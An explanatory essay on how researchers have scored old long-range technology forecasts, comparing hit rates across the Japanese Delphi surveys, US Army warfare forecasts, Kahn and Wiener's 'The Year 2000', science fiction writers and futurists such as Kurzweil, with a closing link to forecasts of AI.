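# Which long-range technology predictions came true, and what their record suggests for AI forecasts

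## How an old technology forecast is scored

Technology forecasting means predicting which machines, materials and techniques will exist, what they will do, and when. Governments use forecasts to decide which research to fund, and armed forces need them because a major weapons programme can take about two decades to get from concept to first use. A forecast's horizon is the number of years between the date it is made and the date it is about, and a long-range forecast has a horizon of ten years or more. The target dates of many long-range forecasts from the 1960s to the 1990s have now passed, and a few researchers have checked how those forecasts turned out.

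Old technology forecasts are usually scored by hit rate, the share that a scorer judges correct under a stated rule. Published hit rates run from under 10% to over 80%. The software engineer Dan Luu scored the futurists Michio Kaku and Ray Kurzweil at 3% and 7%, while *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports 76% to 89% for forecasts about ground warfare. Kurzweil has claimed 86% for the same predictions that Luu scored at 7%. Part of the spread presumably comes from real differences in skill and subject, but the scorer's choices can also move a hit rate by tens of percentage points.

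### From old documents to a percentage

A retrospective study begins with someone choosing which documents to score. The grantmaking foundation that funded *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) chose 17, among them the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* and a 1976 NASA forecast of space technology. Mullins dropped one that only cited other people's forecasts and extracted 769 statements from the rest. Eight were unusable, mostly because of vague wording. For each of the remaining 761, researchers looked for at least two independent sources showing whether the event had happened and in what year. They scored 435 and could not score the rest, more than 40% of the forecasts that had seemed checkable, for lack of time or good enough evidence. Before running the statistical tests, Mullins removed twelve outliers, all of them misses.

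Kott and Perconti studied what writers in the 1990s expected of warfare in 2020. Their five sources ranged from a think-tank report to an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval and air technology, anything too secret to check in open literature, and phrases such as "growing role of information". They also removed caveats. If a forecaster had written that a technology might arrive if some line of research went well, they scored the claim that it will be available by 2020. This made the forecasts scoreable, but the scores can't show whether the forecasters were doubtful about the right things.

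Japan has the longest-running exercise, a Delphi survey held roughly every five years since 1971, in which experts answer separately, see the group's answers and then revise their own. Assessors later check what became of the old topics. *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (Institute for Future Engineering, 2023) describes one recent assessment, which covered 1,596 topics from the surveys of the 1990s. The assessors first sorted the topics using press releases and media reports, then sent those they could not settle to a network of specialists, and left the final verdict to experienced forecasters in each field.

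Scorers still have to guess what a forecaster meant. One forecast, from a 1964 document, was that soldiers would carry a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. Mullins's researchers noticed that the bazooka had existed since 1942 and decided that they were probably misreading the forecast.

### Three rules and one late delivery

Suppose someone predicted in 1990 that driverless carts would deliver parcels along city pavements by 2000. Suppose also that in 2000 a firm had a cart that could follow a pavement but needed a person beside it at every road crossing, and that the first carts to manage the whole trip alone went into service in 2005. Was the forecast right?

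Mullins would have counted the forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. For a ten-year forecast that means three years either way, from 1997 to 2003, so the cart, which came five years late, is a miss. Had the forecaster written in 1980, the forecast would have passed with the same delay, because a twenty-year horizon allows six years of error. Carts in 1995 would also count as a miss, though most people who read "by 2000" would call that a success. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that commissioned the study, raises a similar objection. Mullins treats every statement as a claim that something will *first* happen around a given year, and some of the verdicts look odd as a result. The 30% is a judgement call, as Mullins says. Mullins tried windows from zero (the exact year) up to the full length of the horizon, and the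 comparison with random guessing mostly held until the window changed by about 20 percentage points.

A readiness test scores a forecast by the state of the technology on the due date, regardless of when the technology arrived. Kott and Perconti counted a statement as entirely true if, by 2020 and in any technologically developed country, such a system had passed its tests and demonstrations, was on sale, or was in use even experimentally. They did not require wide adoption, since armies often wait for a war before they buy. Their ten assessors could also give partial credit of roughly a quarter, a half or three quarters. The cart of 2000, which could handle pavements but not crossings, might earn 0.5. Kott and Perconti report both the average of all the scores and the share of statements scoring at least 0.5, so the cart would count as half a hit in the average and a full hit in the share.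 The wording of a forecast also affects its score. In an example Mullins gives, a working flying car fulfils a forecast that flying cars will exist by 2010, but not a forecast that they will be commonplace.

The remaining approach is to ask a panel. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had judges rate the hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, thought very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, gives the scale the eight judges used. Predictions that had come true got a 1 if they were remarkable and a 2 if they were good. A 3 meant "not yet", a 4 plain wrong, and a 5 "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. A panel meeting in 2001 would give the cart mostly 3s, so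 the forecast would fail. The same eight people meeting in 2010 might give it one 1, six 2s and one 3, which averages 2, so it would pass.

The Japanese panels score forecasts the most generously. They sort topics into fully realized, partially realized and not realized as of the day they meet. They do not compare predicted with actual years because, as Yokoo (2011) explains in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, the actual year is often hard to determine. By that standard the cart is a full success from 2005 onwards. In a real case, Japanese experts surveyed just before the announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997 expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. They were wrong by about eighteen years, but a panel using the Japanese rule could still mark the topic as realized.

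The decision to give partial credit matters even more. Yokoo reports that around 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true, counting partial realization. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) separates full from partial realization. About twenty years after the fifth survey, which dates from the early 1990s, assessors found that 10% of its topics had been fully realized and 58% partially. The survey's hit rate is therefore 10% or 68%, depending only on whether partial realization counts. That range covers most of the gap between the hit rates of Luu's futurists and Kott and Perconti's military writers.

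### Baselines, calibration and the Brier score

A hit rate means little without a baseline, a simple rule such as "the trend continues" or "nothing changes" that a forecast has to beat to show skill. Of Mullins's 435 forecasts, 152 (35%) fell inside the window. As a baseline, Mullins calculated that a forecaster who picked dates at random would succeed 21% of the time, assuming horizons spread evenly from 1 to 36 years and events that could fall anywhere in a 59-year span.

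Overall, the forecasts beat random guessing. Mullins also concludes that every forecasting method in the sample did, but the test does not support this. It could only show that a method was worse than guessing, and the lack of such a result does not mean the method was better. Expert judgement, one of the methods, scored 17%. Open Philanthropy finds the random baseline unconvincing and would rather compare old forecasts with a poll of educated people from the same year, or with a straight continuation of the earlier trend. Old forecasting exercises rarely recorded either.

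Hit rates also don't account for confidence. A forecaster who is right half the time did well if they claimed 50% confidence and badly if they claimed 90%. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and Kahn and Wiener's forecasts are a rare chance to test it over the long range. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates in their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to arrive. He finds support in a second list, which they called "less likely" and gave odds of at most five to one in favor, or about 83%. That would put every innovation on the main list above 83%, but only about 45% of them came true.

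The Brier score puts confidence and outcome into one number. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p*, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result; the score is the average of those squares:

Brier score = average of (*p* − outcome)²

A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance scores 0.25. Suppose three forecasters each predict the same five events, three of which happen.

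| Forecaster | Probability given to each of the three events that happened | Probability given to each of the two that did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| C | 80% | 20% | 0.04 |

A has three squared errors of 0.01 and two of 0.81, which add up to 1.65. Dividing by five gives a score of 0.33. A and B both expected all five events and have the same hit rate, 60%. B scores better because B is perfectly calibrated and A is overconfident, but B does only slightly better than answering 50% every time because B, unlike C, had no idea which events would happen. On Muehlhauser's reading, Kahn and Wiener gave each item a probability of 92.5% and 45 in a hundred came true, so their Brier score would be about 0.47, nearly twice as bad as answering 50% every time.

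Calculations like this need probabilities, which old technology forecasts rarely include. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters mostly either didn't state their confidence or used words like "possibly" and "likely", which different readers interpret very differently. The historical record therefore consists almost entirely of hit rates.

### Which forecasts get into the count

People remember forecasts that came true. In 1964 Isaac Asimov described the world of 2014, and in 2014 the press widely praised his predictions as highly accurate. Kott and Perconti call those assessments anecdotal and know of no count to support them. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue from a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasts that correctly predicting an extreme event can even be a sign of poor judgement. Suppose an outcome occurs one year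 in twenty. A forecaster who predicts it every year will eventually be right, with about nineteen misses for every hit, while a careful forecaster who knows the odds will never predict it.

Choosing the forecasters before looking at the results guards against cherry-picking. Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, but then added people with good records from memory for contrast, and warns that this second group may bias the comparison. Kott and Perconti recommend pooling several authors so that one unusually gifted writer cannot dominate the average. Sceptics need to choose forecasters the same way, because a list of famous blunders proves as little as a list of famous hits.

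Easy statements also raise a hit rate. Open Philanthropy's example is a forecast that world population will exceed five billion in ten years. Real documents contain many such statements. One of Mullins's forecasts was that most of the world's people would still be Asian in 2000. Kott and Perconti's list of 81 statements includes one that combat aircraft will carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, and another, by a different author, that neither aircraft nor ground vehicles will have laser weapons. One of the two was almost certain to be right. How hard a forecast looked when it was made is a matter of judgement, and Cold Takes, a blog that reviews the predictions of Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, says it has no clear numerical standard for telling a good record from a bad one.

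Choosing which topics to score can also affect the result, though less visibly. When NISTEP, the Japanese science policy institute, assessed the 1971 survey, it scored 530 of the 644 topics and found 64% at least partly realized. It included topics due before 1991, but included later-dated ones only if they had come true, a rule that could raise the figure but not lower it.

A hit rate doesn't count the important technologies a forecaster failed to predict. If a forecaster lists ten important inventions and eight appear, along with thirty-two others that were not on the list, the hit rate is 80%, but the forecaster foresaw only a fifth of the important inventions. Kott and Perconti did not count such misses and call the omission perhaps a "far more profound limitation" than any uncertainty in their ratings, since an army that fails to foresee an important weapon may first encounter it in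 enemy hands. Counting the misses would require an agreed list of every important technology that appeared, and it is not obvious who could draw one up. Delphi surveys are especially prone to such misses because, as Yokoo notes, they report the middle of the experts' answers, which can leave out the few respondents who foresee a breakthrough.

Researchers have drawn three different lessons from these scores. Albright, like Kott and Perconti, thinks information technology can be predicted decades ahead, and Albright credits the steady trends behind it. Luu concludes that well-known futurists were mostly wrong and that people with deep knowledge of a field did better. Open Philanthropy doubts that we can learn much about long-range forecasting from the old exercises.

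## The view that steady trends make information technology predictable

The hundred innovations that Kahn and Wiener expected by 2000 ranged from pocket telephones to human hibernation. Albright sorted them into nine fields. The eight judges thought that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication had come true, but no more than about half in any of the other fields, which were aerospace, defense, materials, biotechnology and agriculture, health, the environment, lifestyle, and infrastructure and transportation. Albright attributes the difference to the fact that computers and communications were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, and that anyone could see it. If so, a long-range forecast deserves more trust when the technology has a long record of steady improvement.

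### What came true by 2000

Three of the four forecasts that the judges rated highest were about computing or communication. Muehlhauser lists these as cheap high-capacity communication for homes and businesses worldwide (perhaps through "light pipes", or optical fibres), pervasive business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts straight to home receivers. The fourth was a broad forecast about uses for lasers. The judges gave their lowest ratings to two forecasts of human hibernation, one for hours or days and one for months or years, and to forecasts of mining by nuclear explosion and cheap ground-based defenses against ballistic missiles.

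The economist John Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, found much the same pattern when he reread the predictions three decades later. Kay credits Kahn and Wiener with predicting fax machines, real-time banking and credit systems, and personal pagers. Their failed predictions include personal flying platforms, giant supersonic jets, undersea colonies, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light cities at night. Even in electronics they made a large mistake, expecting people to work at terminals connected to a central machine and not foreseeing that processing would become cheap enough for people to own a computer.

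### Why a steady trend would help

In Albright's account, rising capability lets engineers build more complex applications, while falling cost lets more people experiment. Their discoveries lower the cost of the next round of experiments, so the trend sustains itself.

Fast exponential improvement also forgives large mistakes. Kurzweil, in *Turing’s Prophecy*, estimates that a given sum bought about 100 million times as much computer memory in the mid-1990s as in 1948, which is a doubling roughly every 21 months. Suppose a forecaster in 1967 thinks that some service will become practical once computing is a thousand times cheaper. A thousandfold is ten doublings, so at this pace the service arrives around 1985. Now suppose the forecaster has badly misjudged the problem, and the service really needs computing to be ten thousand times cheaper. The delay is

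delay = doubling time × log₂(size of the error)

and log₂ of 10 is about 3.3, so the service comes around six years late, still well before 2000. If the technology improved by only 3% a year, it would take more than 23 years to double, and the same tenfold mistake would cost 78 years.

Kay's examples show that fields other than computing also had impressive trends behind them. In 1939 most people crossed the Atlantic by ocean liner. By 1969 a jet could do it in six hours, and in 1999 it still took six hours. Someone in 1966 who extrapolated from past progress in transport, materials and drugs would have expected far more than happened.

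Kahn and Wiener (1967), in *The Next Thirty-Three Years*, describe their method as picking out long-term trends that seemed likely to continue and extending them into a "surprise-free" projection. They applied it to society as a whole, and among the innovations they forecast, it worked well in one field, information technology.

Albright could reply that jets had become faster without starting the same cycle of cheap experiments. That may well be right, but Albright arrived at the explanation after seeing the scores, and many explanations fit one successful field out of nine. A better test would measure progress and cost in all nine fields up to 1967, then check whether predictions were most accurate in the fields with the steadiest trends. Statistical tests of cost trends, which a later section covers, come closer to this. Kahn and Wiener don't seem to have noticed a difference between computing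 and the other fields. They put all hundred innovations on a single "very likely" list and claimed no extra confidence for the computing predictions.

The 80% figure is also less reliable than it looks. The hundred forecasts covered nine fields, an average of about eleven per field. If the computers and communication field had eleven, judging one forecast differently would change its hit rate by about nine percentage points. Muehlhauser adds that the judges differed greatly in how many of the hundred forecasts they thought had come true, and that they disagreed most over ambiguous wording.

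Two other assessments of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts broadly support the panel's overall result, though neither tests the gap between fields. The futurist Andy Hines tried to grade the same hundred forecasts more strictly than usual, and found that 49% had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% were close. Mullins drew a different sample from the book and, using the 30% window, counted 12 hits out of 32, or 37.5%.

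### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti found a similar gap in a separate set of forecasts. They sorted their 81 statements about the warfare of 2020 into seven categories, then combined these into two groups. Informational technologies mainly sense, process or transmit information, while physical technologies mainly move, power, protect or destroy things.

| Category | Group | Mean accuracy |
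|---|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | Informational | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | Informational | 0.94 |
| Command and control | Informational | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | Physical | 0.75 |
| Protection | Physical | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | Physical | 0.66 |
| Weapons against visible targets | Physical | 0.50 |
| **All 38 informational statements** | | **0.87** |
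| **All 43 physical statements** | | **0.65** |
| **All 81 statements** | | **0.76** |

Every informational category scored higher than every physical one. To check whether chance could explain this, Kott and Perconti converted the scores into hits and misses and compared the two groups' hit rates with a chi-squared test. When they counted scores of 0.5 or more as hits, the informational group had 36 hits out of 38 and the physical group had 30 out of 43. If the groups did not differ, a gap at least that large would occur about four times in a thousand (P = 0.0044). When they counted only scores above 0.5, the informational group had 32 hits out of 38 and the physical group had 27 out of 43, which was weaker evidence of a difference (P = 0.035).

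The test treats the 81 statements as independent, but many are not. At least five of the command-and-control statements describe features of one system, a shared digital picture of the battlefield. Satellites and drones feed it, it refreshes about every 20 seconds, and commanders can use it to see every enemy vehicle, order attacks by clicking on targets and stay connected while they travel. An army that built this system would probably fulfil most of these forecasts at once. The 81 statements therefore provide less evidence than 81 independent ones would, and the true P-values are probably higher than the published ones.

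### Who scored the military forecasts, and when

All ten assessors were senior scientists employed by the US Army, with doctorates and 20 to 30 years of experience. They judged only the statements in fields they said they knew, so each statement received between four and ten verdicts. When the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view rather than the average, and gave extra weight to the people they understood to know most. Both men had run army research on information technology, Kott as head of a network science division and Perconti as director of work on sensors. They note that the final scores did not always match their own opinions. Still, people tend to know of more successful demonstrations in their own field, and may judge it more kindly, so a few assessors from outside the army would have been useful.

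They also scored the forecasts early. The study came out in 2018, so a technology that was not ready then still had up to two years to arrive. The problem is worse for statements from the Army After Next, a project in which officers imagined future warfare, because some of them were about 2025. Nine of the project's fourteen statements are about physical technologies, including vehicles that skim over the terrain without touching it. Early scoring therefore probably lowered the physical group's scores more, though it's hard to say by how much. A new panel could now score the same list against both 2020 and 2025.

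Removing the forecasters' caveats could also have widened the gap, if the forecasters were more doubtful about lasers and engines than about networks. The published list omits the caveats, so readers can't use it to check whether they were.

Some of the sorting is debatable and some of the physical forecasts contradict each other, but neither problem explains much of the gap between the two groups' mean scores. The cyber and electronic warfare category includes at least four statements about weapons that disable electronics with microwaves, radio-frequency energy or electromagnetic pulses, which sound fairly physical. The category averaged 0.94, so nearly all four must have scored well. Moving them to the physical group would narrow the gap from 0.22 to about 0.19. The physical group also contains two pairs of contradictory forecasts, one about laser weapons and one about electromagnetic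 guns. If one forecast in each pair was right, dropping all four would raise the group's mean only from 0.65 to about 0.67.

### Other explanations for the gap

Kott and Perconti call the reasons for the difference "far from obvious". They suspect the difference has to do with the nature and maturity of the technologies, and leave the question to further research.

Wording probably explains some of it. The informational list includes "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield", from a book published in 2000, and a forecast that multispectral sensors, which record several bands of light at once, will be available. Satellites had carried such sensors since the 1970s. The physical list, by contrast, includes a forecast that an aircraft will carry a light combat vehicle, with its crew inside, over more than 1,500 kilometers at up to 200 kilometers an hour. But plenty of statements don't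 fit this pattern. The informational list also has palm-sized drones relaying pictures from several hundred yards ahead, and the physical list has the rather vague "A cruise missile will be stealthy". Nobody asked experts in the 1990s how likely each statement seemed, so we have no baseline for judging which group was harder.

Giving credit for prototypes may also have favoured information technology. Kott and Perconti gave full credit for a working system even if armies used it only experimentally. A team can add a new sensor or piece of software to an existing vehicle fairly cheaply, whereas a new kind of vehicle may need a programme lasting two decades. A 1996 forecast about the tanks of 2020 could therefore fail because no government paid for the tank, even if engineers could have built it. The same 24 years allow for many generations of electronics, so designers of a networked radio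 get several chances to correct their mistakes.

The Japanese Delphi surveys provide some evidence for this. Yokoo reports why expert panels thought topics from the surveys of 1971 to 1992 had not come true. Technical difficulty was the most common reason overall, but cost was also a major obstacle in energy, transport, construction, space and marine technology, and in some cases the one named most often. In communications and electronics, the panels were more likely than in other fields to say that a rival technology had done the job first.

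Predictions about information technology may also have scored well because the field moved fast. Albright's judges and Kott and Perconti's assessors would still have counted a prediction as a hit if the technology arrived ten years early. Forecasters who are too optimistic about every field will look accurate in whichever one advances fastest, even if they have no special insight into it.

Early forecasts of the computer market followed a similar pattern. The IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* describes a study in which the marketing researchers Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho examined predictions published between the mid-1940s and 1964. Experts underestimated computers only until about 1950. In the 1950s they became wildly optimistic, and their forecasts held up because sales soared too. From about 1958 their forecasts were more realistic, which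 is some evidence for Albright's view, since by then they had a few years of growth to learn from.

Scoring forecasts by whether a technology arrived within a window around the predicted date can separate foresight from fast progress, because a technology that arrives too early counts against the forecast. Mullins used such a window, but put computing in the same category as all other technology. The difference between foresight and fast progress may not matter much to someone deciding which research to fund, since a technology that arrives early is still worth having prepared for. It matters more to anyone who wants to know when a technology will arrive.

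### A check from Japan

Japan's surveys provide the best support for the gap that does not depend on Kahn and Wiener or on the US Army. Yokoo finds that the share of topics that had fully come true was high in information and communication technology and low in transport and energy. This evidence is stronger because full realization is the stricter of the two Japanese standards.

When Yokoo includes partly realized topics, the relatively high scores shift to fields close to everyday life, such as health care, life science, safety and the environment. The panels judged some of these topics generously. In 2009, for example, they marked "artificial intelligence technology that mimics the thought process in the brain" as partly realized, eight years ahead of the forecast. But life science did move faster than the experts had expected. Of 46 life science topics from the 1992 survey that they had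 forecast for after 2010, 29 had at least partly come true by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics arrived ahead of time. Long-range forecasts can therefore look good in fields other than information technology, at least if partly realized topics count.

In a newer assessment of topics from the 1990s surveys, about 70% had come true at least in part, according to the Institute for Future Engineering's summary. The summary gives no separate figure for each field, so it does not settle the question.

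### What the trend left out

Forecasters of information technology did better at predicting what people would be able to do than at predicting the equipment they would use. Japanese experts expected in 1971 that a worldwide computer network would handle travel and hotel reservations, and in 1992 that people would browse books and films in electronic libraries. Both came true at least in part. The 1992 survey also expected ISDN, a digital telephone standard, to connect almost every country by 2004, but panels later judged that an alternative technology had overtaken it. An earlier survey was similarly wrong about optical memory cards for digital books. The falling cost of computing made electronic books likely, but forecasters couldn't use it to predict which devices people would read them on. Yokoo and Okuwada (2012), in *Validity of foresight derived from the evaluation of past activities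 in Japan*, also value the surveys for the directions they suggest.

Some of the most important developments surprised even insiders. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* points out that people who had helped create computers and wireless telephones underestimated how successful they would be. Bill Gates had to rewrite *The Road Ahead* in 1996, a year after it came out, because Microsoft had since reorganized its software business around the internet. *Taking apart the roads ahead* uses this example to argue that even experts could not have seen the internet's importance until the public was already adopting it. It adds that people often forget bad forecasts about information technology. That objection applies less to Albright or to Kott and Perconti, who scored whole lists of forecasts, including the misses. But their hit rates don't account for inventions missing from the lists,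 such as the personal computer.

Some problems in information technology also need more than cheap hardware. In 1992 Japanese experts expected that by 2009 better verification methods would let programmers write large, error-free software quickly. This had not happened by the end of 2009, and the panels blamed technical difficulty. Early forecasts of artificial intelligence are a better-known exception to the good record of information technology forecasts.

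## Whether well-known futurists were right

Most of the forecasts scored so far came from research institutes, armies and panels of experts, but individual writers such as Isaac Asimov and Ray Kurzweil have reached far more readers. In 2022 two people scored such writers and reached opposite conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, thought their record looked "fine". Dan Luu found that none of the well-known futurists he could score got more than 10% of their predictions right.

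### Three science fiction writers

Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and critics often reply that nobody can foresee events so far ahead. The economist Tyler Cowen raised this objection by asking how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, leaving aside those famous for getting big things right. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky tries to answer the question by looking at people who are famous for something else. He vaguely remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", searched for the phrase, and took the names that came up: Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

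This choice isn't perfectly neutral, because Karnofsky briefly checked that the three had made relevant predictions, and a novelist whose imagined future soon looked silly may be less likely to be counted among the Big Three. But it is much better than starting from predictions people remember because they came true.

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the research firm Arb Research did the scoring, which took about eight weeks. They gathered 475 files of essays, books and interviews, roughly a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and ignored the fiction. They found predictions by text search and reading, then worked with contractors to mark each one as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Many predictions had no date, so Arb assigned them the author's average horizon.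 Karnofsky then kept only predictions with horizons of 30 years or more and left the ambiguous cases and near misses out of the hit rates.

| Predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44% (23 of 52) | 47% (129 of 277) | 32% (19 of 60) |
| About what technology can do | 73% (11 of 15) | 51% (85 of 167) | 41% (14 of 34) |
| Difficult (rated 4 or 5) | 48% (10 of 21) | 58% (14 of 24) | 6% (1 of 17) |
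| Difficult, technological and dated | 83% (5 of 6) | 55% (6 of 11) | 0% (0 of 1) |

In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be in preparation, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke predicted in 1964 that satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their location, but in 1949 he had expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. Heinlein predicted both that there would probably still be no cure for the common cold and that medicine would conquer colds, cancer and tooth decay, so one of his predictions about colds had to be right. Some of his other correct predictions were that people would not achieve things that are probably impossible, such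 as time travel.

The scoring took a lot of judgement, as Arb's file on Clarke shows. Arb took a sentence about the future jobs of robots, from a 1986 book about life in 2019, and scored each job separately. It marked undersea explorers, construction workers, crime fighters and nuclear plant inspectors right, and "cybernetic companions" wrong. The evidence for crime fighters included a robot that Dallas police used in 2016 to kill a suspect with a bomb. In a book that Arb dates to 1960, Clarke wrote that surgeons would some day operate on patients a world away, and that machines might one day assemble solid objects from the atoms upwards. He gave no date for either, so Arb assigned both to 1997. It marked the surgery prediction wrong because remote operations are still rare. It marked the other right as a prediction of 3D printing, although 3D printers do not place individual atoms.

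In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model repeat the exercise on an article Asimov wrote for the *Toronto Star*. Of the ten predictions that matched Arb's, the model gave seven the same score, and it was generally harsher. The agreement is not fully independent because Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's. Even the more consistent of the two models Spicer tried found between 12 and 17 predictions in the article, depending on the run. Loosely written prose doesn't contain a fixed number of predictions, so the total used to calculate a hit rate depends on the reader.

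The difficulty ratings are also hard to trust. Difficult predictions ought to fail more often than easy ones. Heinlein's did, but Asimov's and Clarke's difficult predictions came true slightly more often than their predictions overall. With only 21 and 24 predictions, that could be luck. It could also be hindsight, because the raters knew what had happened and may have rated predictions as more difficult if they had come true.

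Karnofsky calls Asimov's record impressive, Heinlein's bad and Clarke's somewhere in between. He thinks the three were perhaps "mediocre" as a group, but not clueless. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, similarly concludes that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky sees the same pattern in Kahn and Wiener, who were right about 45% of the time. He thinks forecasters often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right, and look foolish only because they claimed to be nearly certain.

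Karnofsky expects today's forecasts of transformative AI to do better. The novelists gave no probabilities and hardly any reasoning, while AI forecasters have surveyed hundreds of researchers, and Open Philanthropy's staff put thousands of hours into reports that weigh arguments and counterarguments. Most of the authors had also trained themselves in calibration. Even if this work turned out not to help, he thinks the forecasts would deserve serious attention. Someone who thought them equally likely to resemble Asimov's difficult predictions (48% right) or Heinlein's (6%) would still give them about a 27% chance of being right. That figure is only a rough guide, because the hit rate of a mixed list is weak evidence about any one event on it.

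### The futurists on Wikipedia's list

Luu similarly wanted to learn which forecasting methods had worked in the past, so that he could judge new forecasts by their methods, because most people who make forecasts for the next 10 to 50 years have no long-range record of their own. When all the futurists on Wikipedia's list did badly, he added some forecasters who had done better.

| Forecaster | Hit rate | What Luu scored |
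|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | 3% | About half of a 1997 book |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 7% | 59 predictions from a list on Wikipedia |
| Patrick Dixon, business writer | 10% | A 1998 book |
| Steve Yegge, software engineer | 50% | Nine predictions from 2004 |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | 100% | 23 bets, by Caplan's own count |
| Bill Gates and other Microsoft leaders | None given | Memos from the 1990s, without dates for most claims |

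Several other futurists on Wikipedia's list made predictions too vague to score or wrote mainly about dates that are still far off. Luu counted a prediction that two things would happen as correct only if both did, and he did not score statements that something "may" happen, because no outcome could make them false.

The Microsoft memos became public through the legal case against the company. Luu admires them for their detail. They predicted that the web browser would become a "platform" for other software, more important than any operating system, and described how Microsoft might fail to control it. Luu would rate them about as highly as Yegge, whose score rises to seven or eight out of nine with credit for getting the direction of change right.

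Luu admits that he chose these successes from memory, so some of them may have been lucky. He doubts that luck explains Yegge's record, because Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him. The Microsoft case is more doubtful. In 1995 Gates wrote "The Internet Tidal Wave", one of the memos that Luu admires, but he also published *The Road Ahead*, which he soon had to rewrite. Someone who started with the book would think less of his foresight. Luu himself mentions Steve Ballmer, another Microsoft leader, who had equally good information but saw "no chance" of the iPhone winning a significant market share.

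Caplan's perfect score is also weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because he mostly takes the safe side of bets against people with extreme views, in one case at odds of 1 to 100. Luu notes that someone who bets like this will never predict a big change until it is already very likely.

Yegge's predictions also had shorter horizons, mostly five to ten years, while many of Kurzweil's looked ten or twenty years ahead. Luu answers that the futurists' short-range predictions were much less accurate than Yegge's. That supports his low opinion of the futurists, but he still has very little evidence that deep knowledge of a field helps at horizons beyond ten years. The memos might be such evidence, but without dates they have no hit rate to compare.

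### Big ideas and shallow knowledge

Luu thinks the futurists failed mainly because they applied one or two big ideas to every subject and knew little about most of those subjects. Alvin Toffler's big idea was that change was accelerating. In *Future Shock* (1970) he pointed out that people could travel at 100 miles an hour in the 1880s, 400 in 1938, 800 by 1958 and 18,000 in orbit soon afterwards, and he invited readers to imagine the trend continuing. Luu notes that Toffler tended to choose trends that were about to stop.

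A forecaster can get a trend right and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Dixon correctly expected phone lines to become cheaper, and concluded that by 2005 homes would have a huge number of them. He also thought calls would become so cheap that phone companies would stop tracking them individually. Luu objects that a record of a call takes up far less data than the call itself, and Dixon expected storage to become cheap as well.

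Luu also accuses the futurists of "rounding up", or reading every ambiguous fact in favour of the big idea, and of never seriously studying their mistakes. Pessimists did the same. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and he later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". Yegge, by contrast, thought readers of Luu's earlier review had graded his own predictions too generously.

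Two of the futurists complicate this diagnosis. Kaku is a physicist and interviewed more than 150 scientists for his book. He foresaw that the usual method of making chips would run into trouble, but he misjudged when, and he was too confident that optical, molecular or DNA computers would make the microprocessor obsolete by 2020. Gerard O'Neill, who wrote about space colonies, paid more attention to earlier futurists' errors than anyone else on the list. He noticed that they had underestimated spaceflight, and he seems to have overcorrected by predicting that many space colonies would exist by about 2010.

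Luu may have found the futurists' knowledge shallow partly because he knew that their predictions had failed, but he also criticizes the reasoning behind some correct predictions. Dixon, for example, was right that software would go on having bugs, but he thought the reason was that programmers would always be busy rewriting it for new chips. Luu works in computing, so he can check this reasoning, and he says that hardly any bugs arise that way. It is less clear how well he could check reasoning about medicine or economics.

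### Kurzweil's record, from 7% to 86%

Kurzweil has had more of his predictions scored than any other living futurist in this dispute, and the scores differ widely. The 86% comes from his own tally of 147 predictions, in which he counted 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct" (off by a year or two), 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, repeated the figure in an article that cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu scored the version of that list available when the article came out and found 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7 of 62 if he included some borderline entries.

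The two figures don't describe exactly the same predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) already quotes the score of 127 out of 147, so that score can't have covered the predictions for 2019, which looked further ahead and make up much of the Wikipedia list.

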